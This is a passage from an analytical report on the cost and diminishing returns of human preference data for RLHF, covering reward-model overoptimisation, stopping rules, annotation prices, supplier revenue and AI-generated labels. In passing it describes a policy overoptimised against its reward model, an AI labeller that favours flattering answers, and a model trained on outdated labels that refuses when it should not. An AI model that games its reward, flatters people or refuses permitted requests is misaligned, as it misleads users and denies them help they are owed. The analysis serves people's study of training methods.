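| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
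| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The twelfth version was overfitted. A developer looking only at engagement could have concluded that human feedback would bring no further improvement, but the next two versions brought large gains. Meta's main remedy was to optimise less aggressively rather than to collect more data. It capped the reward model's win rate at 65%, aimed for 60%, and began to treat a large difference between the two sets of prompts as a warning. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped unless they had covered the responses that the reward model was overrating.

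The evidence for the ceiling is weak. Versions 11 and 14 had win rates above 65% on user prompts, yet they were two of the three most successful versions. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limits, but their appendix gives 68.1% for version 14, and elsewhere they describe keeping win rates below 70%.

The failure stands out more clearly in the difference between the two sets of prompts, which was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But one clear failure is not enough to establish where the danger begins.

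A low win rate from the reward model isn't reliable evidence of a plateau either. The reward model scored version 15 only slightly higher than version 14 on internal prompts, yet depth of engagement rose by 5%.

Capping the reward model's win rate also limits the gain from each round. Before launch, the reward model's win rates were 2 to 7 points higher than human win rates. A team that aims for a 60% reward model win rate can therefore expect small gains in human tests, and needs tests large enough to detect them.

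### Whether another batch is worth its cost

A developer should buy another batch as long as its expected gain is worth more than its cost:

value of one unit of quality × expected gain in quality > cost of the batch

When developers weigh the gain from further improvement against its cost, they should measure the gain in the finished policy, because users don't benefit from a more accurate reward model by itself. The cost should include checking the data, retraining and testing. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) also recommends weighing potential improvements against the cost of labels. In *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, Ishibashi and Hino (2021) turn a similar idea into a formal rule for Bayesian models that relates the change in error from one more example to the cost of annotating it.

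Pullar-Strecker and colleagues express the total cost of a classifier as

C = (1 − a)mn + jl

where a is its accuracy, m the cost of a mistake, n the number of predictions it will make in its lifetime, j the number of labels and l the cost of each label. One of their examples is a system that reads 336,000 mammograms. They estimate the cost of a mistake at $10,742 and of a label at $13.60. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would save about $3.6 million, enough to pay for 265,000 labels. In another example, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, a mistake costs $20 and a label costs $1. The same improvement would save $40, which pays for 40 labels.

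The same flat-looking learning curve could therefore justify stopping in one project and continuing in another. A popular chat model writes so many responses that an improvement could be worth paying for even if it is too small to detect in a test of 1,000 comparisons. However, it is hard to estimate the monetary cost of a slightly worse answer.

Diminishing returns determine where the rule says to stop. Suppose each doubling of the data adds the same amount of quality, worth V to the developer, and each comparison costs l. With M comparisons already collected, one more is worth about V/(M ln 2), so the developer should stop when

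M ≈ 1.44 V / l

If each doubling of the dataset is worth $200,000 and each comparison costs $2 in total, the stopping point is about 144,000 comparisons. Halving the cost per comparison would double the stopping point.

Sometimes a developer needs to reach a specific target, such as a minimum win rate for launch. Mahmood and colleagues minimise the cost of the data plus a penalty for missing the target. In their example, a startup building an object detector loses $1 million if it misses its target, and each labelled image costs $1. A single purchase of 200,000 images makes sense only if it raises the chance of reaching the target by at least 20 percentage points. If no purchase raises the chance enough to cover its cost, the startup should buy nothing, even if more images would still improve the detector.

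### Finding the cause of a plateau

These calculations require an estimate of how much the next batch of data will add, which depends on why progress has slowed. The amount of data is often not the main constraint. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 290,000 of their curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair collection, and it outperformed the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

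A developer can start with the checks that need the fewest new labels, such as training a larger reward model on the same comparisons. Best-of-N selection can also help. According to Interconnects, Apple used it with reward models before reinforcement learning to test how much its checkpoints could still improve.

The table lists common symptoms and what to try next. Several causes can be present at once, so a developer should change one thing at a time where possible.

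| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs from familiar prompts add nothing, but a small batch on new topics helps | Too little variety | Collect new prompts and more varied responses |
| Careful annotators often reject the recorded labels | Noisy labels | Clean the test set first, then improve the instructions and tools |
| The reward model does well on old batches but poorly on the newest one | Stale responses | Compare the current policy's responses |
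| A larger reward model does clearly better with the same comparisons | A reward model that is too small | Use the larger model before buying more data |
| People prefer the best-of-N responses, but the trained policy does not improve | Weak policy training | Change the algorithm, the KL budget or the starting checkpoint |
| The reward model's win rate rises sharply on one set of prompts and falls on another | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint and label the responses that the reward model overrates |
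| Scores are flat, but the policy still gains on a harder test or against a much older version | A saturated or undersized test | Replace or enlarge the test |
| A fresh, varied and carefully labelled batch adds nothing on a large enough test | A collection process that has run out of value | Stop buying, or change what annotators do |

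## What continued human feedback costs

Whether another batch of comparisons is worth buying depends on its price and its expected gain. Published prices range from ten cents to more than ten dollars per comparison. As the pool of data grows, a developer has to buy more comparisons to get the same improvement, so each improvement costs more even if the price per comparison stays the same.

### Prices per comparison

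Few buyers publish what they pay, so many of the available prices come from companies that sell annotation, such as Digital Divide Data. Another price range comes from *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs*, a vendor's marketing page. Lambert writes from the buyer's side. The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* uses an older figure, which it credits to a 2024 paper by Lee and others (not the Lee who studied rewritten prompts).

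| What the developer buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General comparison | $0.10 to $0.50 | *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs* |
| General comparison | Well under $1 to several dollars | Digital Divide Data |
| Human comparison, 2024 | $0.67 | *The Economics of Alignment* |
| Human comparison, 2026 | About $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt | Lambert |
| Legal, medical or financial expert's task | $1.50 to $8.00 or more | *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs* |
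| AI label, 2026 | Less than $0.01 | Lambert |

The lowest prices are only enough for quick work. At $0.10 per comparison, an annotator who spends two minutes on each earns $3 an hour, before the vendor takes its share.

Hourly pay gives a rough check on the expert prices. Specialists who train AI models earn up to $100 an hour, according to Business Insider reporting cited in Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). The article is about Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (July 2026). A client would therefore pay roughly $150 an hour for the best-paid experts. At that rate, a ten-minute comparison would cost $25, and $8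 would buy about three minutes.

The price per comparison will probably rise during a project, because responses of similar quality take longer to compare and some prompts eventually need a specialist. Lambert adds that vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, so a pilot project can make later data look cheaper than it will be.

Developers also pay for comparisons they never use. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that did not go into their final models. NVIDIA discarded about half of its annotations for HelpSteer2, which roughly doubled the cost of each annotation it kept.

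Lambert estimates that a smaller six-week contract costs about $500,000. In 2024, he estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. This is the largest public estimate for a single model. If Meta bought as many comparisons as it had for Llama 2, about 1.4 million, each would have cost about $7 to $14. Meta has not published the number of comparisons for Llama 3.1, so this calculation only checks whether the estimate is plausible.

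### Why each point costs more than the last

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and buys more in batches of 50,000 at $5 per comparison, or $250,000 per batch. These prices and quantities are invented. Suppose also that the reward model's accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points each time the number of comparisons doubles, the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured.

| Batch | Pool before | Pool after | Gain in accuracy | Cost per point gained |
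|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 150,000 | 0.64 points | $390,000 |
| Second | 150,000 | 200,000 | 0.46 points | $550,000 |
| Third | 200,000 | 250,000 | 0.35 points | $710,000 |

The third batch costs over 80% more per point than the first, although the annotators have not become slower, less careful or more expensive.

The cost per point rises in proportion to the pool because the gain comes from doubling, and doubling a pool takes as many new comparisons as it already contains. The first further 1.1 points require 100,000 comparisons and cost $500,000. The next 1.1 points require 200,000 and cost $1 million, and the 1.1 points after that cost $2 million. If l is the price of a comparison, M the size of the pool and g the gain per doubling, the cost of a further point is about

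l · M · ln 2 / g

With these numbers, a point costs $315,000 when the pool holds 100,000 comparisons and $3.15 million when it holds a million.

The example leaves out some costs of real improvement. If harder pairs raised the price to $10 per comparison by the third batch, that batch would cost $1.4 million per point. The developer also has to test each new policy. Reliably detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 comparisons, which adds $24,500, or nearly 10%, to the cost of every batch.

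The 1.1-point rate also may not hold for a pool this large, and it describes the reward model, not the policy. A developer making this calculation for a real product should use its own learning curve and, if possible, the policy's win rate.

### What a tenfold gain in efficiency would change

In simulations by Asghari and colleagues, online collection with carefully chosen pairs matched ordinary offline collection while using a tenth as many comparisons. If the same held for reward model accuracy with real annotators, the developer in the example could reach its current accuracy with 10,000 comparisons for $50,000, instead of 100,000 for $500,000.

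However, the saving on further improvement would be temporary. Suppose the developer keeps its old comparisons, and each new one is as useful as ten old ones. Each batch of 50,000 new comparisons then has the same effect as 500,000 old ones.

| Batch | Cost per point, old method | Cost per point, tenfold efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First | $390,000 | $88,000 |
| Second | $550,000 | $260,000 |
| Third | $710,000 | $420,000 |

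The first batch raises accuracy by 2.8 points under the new method, compared with 0.64 under the old one. By the third batch, each additional point costs more than it did in the old method's first batch. The developer is much better off because its reward model is already more accurate, but returns still diminish. Only a method whose advantage kept growing with the amount of data would change this, and the evidence for such growth is a projection.

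Greater efficiency might not reduce spending either. Under the purchase rule from the last section, a developer should stop at about 1.44V/l comparisons, where V is the value of each doubling and l is the price of a comparison. The total budget is therefore about 1.44V, regardless of the price. If comparisons became ten times cheaper, the developer should buy ten times as many and spend the same amount. If each comparison became ten times as informative, the developer should buy the same number as before and would get a better model for the same money.

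A company whose number of users doubles has twice as much to gain from the same improvement in each response, so it can reasonably double its spending on preference data even though each further comparison adds less than the last. This is one reason rising budgets are weak evidence that returns have stopped diminishing.

### Developers' budgets and suppliers' revenue

The Verge reported in *Feeding the machine* in December 2025 that there are no good statistics on what AI developers spend on human data. It gave a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for that year. About five companies accounted for most of it.

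Suppliers' revenue is somewhat better documented, although many of the figures come from company statements or unnamed sources. The most solid figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and that 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (2026) covers Handshake, a job site for graduates that now also supplies people to train AI. In August 2026, Inc. Russia relayed a TechCrunch report on Micro1, a smaller supplier.

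| Supplier | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial document |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, annualised, by July 2026 | Statement by its chief executive |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion a year, annualised, from AI training | Two unnamed people |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year, annualised, by August 2026 | One unnamed source |

Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it shows a company's current rate of sales, not its revenue over a full year. Doubling Mercor's first-half revenue gives about $1.2 billion. Its full-year 2025 revenue was below $614 million, which would be about 6% of The Verge's industry estimate.

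Most of this revenue passes through the suppliers to their contractors. Mercor was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day in February 2026, according to Мінфін, and more than $4 million a day by July, according to Outlook Business. The July figure comes to about $1.5 billion a year. That is slightly more than 60% to 70% of $2 billion, but close enough to make the chief executive's statement credible. Inc. Russia writes that Micro1 keeps 60% to 70% of its revenue, but the same article estimates its net revenue at $150 million to $200 million, which is 30% to 40% of the total. Contractors probably receive the 60% to 70%.

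OpenAI, by contrast, expected its annual spending on training data to fall from $500 million to $200 million, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Training data can also include licensed text, so the forecast may have little to do with human feedback. It is also hard to reconcile with The Verge's estimate that five companies together spent close to $10 billion, an average of almost $2 billion each. Either OpenAI spends much less than its competitors, or the two figures measure different things.

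Investors are betting on further growth. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes chief executive Brendan Foody's claim in the announcement that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Later that month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and hoped to sell to Chinese model developers, among others.

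None of these revenue figures separates preference comparisons from the other things suppliers sell. They show that developers want more human work of some kind, but not whether developers are buying more comparisons.

### Where the extra money goes

Total spending on human data can grow even as each additional comparison adds less, because developers can spend the extra money on other kinds of it. A developer with a million comparisons may have very few records of an accountant closing a company's books. The model could learn more from the first thousand such records than from another hundred thousand comparisons of chat responses.

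Press reports describe a shift towards hiring experts. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that early suppliers such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, but that Mercor and most of its competitors now recruit experts. *Feeding the machine* attributes most recent improvements to new training techniques that use smaller datasets, which specialists in fields like programming and finance make to order. Surge AI claims that its workforce includes Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals, according to a 2026 feature quoted by beSpacific.

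Some of these specialists demonstrate how to do a task, and the model learns to imitate them. Their demonstrations differ from the written examples that Meta stopped buying for Llama 2, which were ordinary chat answers that the model could already match. Lambert thinks models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Paying for demonstrations therefore makes most sense where the model still fails.

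Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric has ten criteria. Some are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and others are principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. A language model checks each response against the list, and the results become the reward in reinforcement learning.

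A rubric can remain useful for longer than a comparison, which becomes less relevant once the policy stops writing responses like the ones compared. The museum rubric applies to any response to its prompt, including those from later policies. But it covers only that prompt, and it provides no further training signal once a policy satisfies every criterion. Language models can also write rubrics, as they do in several of Lambert's examples, so using more rubrics doesn't always require more paid human work.

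Developers buy training environments for models that carry out tasks with software. An environment is typically a simulated workplace or program with a task and a checker that determines whether the model succeeded. For example, after a specialist designs an accounting task and defines a correct result, a model can attempt it thousands of times without further human judgement. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments, in July 2026. According to 茄子, some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in some settings.

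*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that demand has moved from labelling towards tasks, environments and checkers. People in the industry said that a record of a user's actions in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A full recording of someone doing a piece of work can sell for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500), enough to pay for 300 comparisons at $5 each.

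Lambert also describes paying people to write prompts, which determine the topics a model practises on, and to produce tasks at the limit of what models can do. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' experiments, where new questions helped more than new solutions to old ones. A harder prompt can also make ordinary comparisons informative again if the responses to it differ in quality.

New buyers also add to the total. Outlook Business reports that part of Mercor's growth came from application companies that now train their own models. Such a company may have no comparisons yet, so it starts on the steep part of its learning curve. A supplier's sales can therefore rise even if its oldest customers gain very little from further comparisons. This effect must be small at Mercor so far, because about 91% of its first-half revenue came from developers of general-purpose models.

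Buyers have also become more demanding. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, training with and without a dataset to see what it contributes. They have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. Ablations can show whether the data helped, so they are better evidence of its value than a large order, which shows only that the buyer expected it to help.

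Other kinds of data may also have a commercial advantage, because vendors can sell some datasets to several customers. Micro1 can do this with a gross margin of 80% to 90%, according to Inc. Russia. Comparisons of the latest responses from one developer's model are much less useful to anyone else, so that developer usually has to pay the full cost.

### AI labels as a substitute

At less than a cent per label, a language model could label the 50,000 comparisons in the earlier example for under $500, instead of $250,000. Researchers have used language models this way since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. In that method, a language model reads a prompt, two responses and a principle chosen at random from a written list, called a constitution, and picks the response that fits the principle better. The developer then trains on these choices as if people had made them.

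Early studies suggested that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback, but Lambert notes that they tested mainly chat. In later academic work, AI-labelled preference data also performed about as well as human data. But he writes that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study has examined the right balance of human and AI data across a broad range of tasks.

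Skywork's 2025 experiment is one of the few to compare human checking of preference pairs directly with checking by language models. Human checking improved the reward model far more. The human checkers could use a search engine and other tools, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary annotators. The language models did better when they could see pairs that people had already checked, so human judgements were valuable even when a model did the labelling.

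The Qwen team's results look better for AI labels. A model trained on UltraFeedback's 100,000 AI-labelled comparisons scored slightly higher on Arena Hard than one trained on 7,000 human-labelled comparisons from HelpSteer2. At a cent each, the AI labels would have cost $1,000. The human labels would have cost at least $35,000 at $5 each, and several times that with NVIDIA's three or more annotators per response. But the datasets also differ in prompts and responses, and the AI judge that scored the models may have favoured the one trained on AI labels.

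Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. To see why this matters for cost, suppose one person picks the better response 75% of the time, with independent errors. A language model picks it 85% of the time but gets the same 15% of pairs wrong however often the developer asks.

| Labels per pair | People | Language model |
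|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 85% |
| 9 | 95% | 85% |

One AI label is about as accurate as the majority vote of three people, which would cost $15. A developer who needs 90% accuracy has to pay five people a total of $25, because more AI labels never correct the remaining errors. People also share biases, such as a liking for long answers, so adding people would improve accuracy more slowly in practice.

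Mercor, which sells human data, argues in *synthetic data* that the labelling model's biases pass into the model being trained and that models tend to prefer their own style. Lambert also cites research showing that language models judge inconsistently and favour their own responses, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on Mercor alone. Mercor also claims that synthetic data alone is generally thought unable to produce a model better than the best existing one. This is less convincing as a general rule, because in mathematics and programming a model can write many solutions and train on those that a program confirms, without a better model to teach it.

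To find an AI labeller's biases, a developer has to compare its labels with people's. If the true agreement is about 85%, a random sample of 1,200 pairs measures it to within two percentage points. One human judgement per pair would cost $6,000, and five per pair would cost $30,000 but give a more reliable standard. This is far cheaper than having people label everything, but the developer should repeat the comparison whenever the labelling model, the policy or the kind of prompt changes, because the agreement rate may change too.

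Buyers can also unintentionally buy AI-generated labels. 虎嗅网 relays claims that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. A developer who bought this data would pay the price of human labels for ones that carry a language model's biases, and would lose an independent check on those biases.

### Sending only some pairs to people

A developer can use AI labels for most pairs and pay people to judge the difficult ones. According to Lambert, later studies of a broader range of tasks, including some reasoning, found that this arrangement worked best.

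*RLTHF* (2025) proposes using human feedback to correct a language model's preference labels. The language model labels all the pairs, and the developer trains a reward model on these labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores then helps to identify pairs the language model probably mislabelled. For example, a pair is suspect if the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. People correct these pairs, the developer retrains the reward model on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

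According to *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains*, a page by the vendor Claru, *RLTHF* matched full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. Claru presents these as labels from domain experts that replace crowdsourced ones. But *RLTHF* describes people correcting a language model's labels, so the result doesn't show that a few experts can replace a crowd.

For 100,000 comparisons, sending 7% to people at $5 each would cost $35,000, and AI labels for the whole set would add $1,000. The total of $36,000 would be 93% less than the $500,000 cost of using human labels throughout. But the pairs sent to people are the hard ones, which may need slower and better-paid annotators. At $25 each, the total would rise to $176,000 and the saving would fall to 65%.

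This kind of selection works best for mistakes that stand out. If the language model consistently prefers flattering answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and its scores will agree with the wrong labels. Those pairs won't look suspicious, so people won't review them. A developer can guard against this by having people also judge a small random sample, including pairs on which the two models agree.

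Mixed labelling makes comparisons cheaper, but each new one still adds less as the dataset grows. It also shifts human annotators' time from producing the bulk of the data towards handling hard cases and checking the labels that models produce.

### Costs that recur

Some human feedback remains necessary even after a learning curve flattens, because the curve describes only one task under one set of standards. When a model gains a new capability, such as generating images or using software, existing comparisons contain little or no information about how to use it well. AI labels may not help much at first either. Lambert argues that people remain essential at the limits of what models can do, where no model is yet reliable enough to judge.

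A change of policy can make old labels wrong. If a developer decides that its model should give cautious medical information instead of refusing, the old comparisons that favoured refusals now train the model to refuse when it shouldn't. AI labels are easier to update, because the developer can rewrite the relevant principle, relabel 100,000 pairs for about $1,000, and then pay people to check a sample. With human labels alone, it would have to write new instructions, retrain the annotators and buy new comparisons.

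New languages and new groups of users also require new judgements. Meta, for example, needed extra preference pairs to stop its characters from answering Hindi speakers in English. Someone who reads Hindi has to notice a fault like this before a developer can decide what data to buy.

Developers may have to pay some start-up costs more than once. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, according to Outlook Business. A developer who moves to another supplier must again agree on instructions, calibrate new annotators, and probably discard part of the early batches.

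Evaluation is the most persistent cost. Language models can score responses cheaply, but Lambert notes that people still have to create the tests and establish the correct answers. Tests can also become less useful over time or turn out to be faulty. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. For qualities like tone, the standard is what people prefer, so an AI judge is accurate only to the extent that it agrees with them.

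The cost of human evaluation grows with the number of groups a developer checks separately. Testing for a 52% win rate in each of ten languages takes about 49,000 comparisons in total. At $5 per comparison, this costs $245,000 per release, almost as much as a training batch in the earlier example.

Diminishing returns make these tests more expensive, because smaller gains are harder to detect. If the win rate from each round falls from 52% to 51%, the developer needs four times as many comparisons, and the cost for ten languages rises to $980,000 per release. A developer can avoid much of this cost by releasing less often and testing several rounds together.
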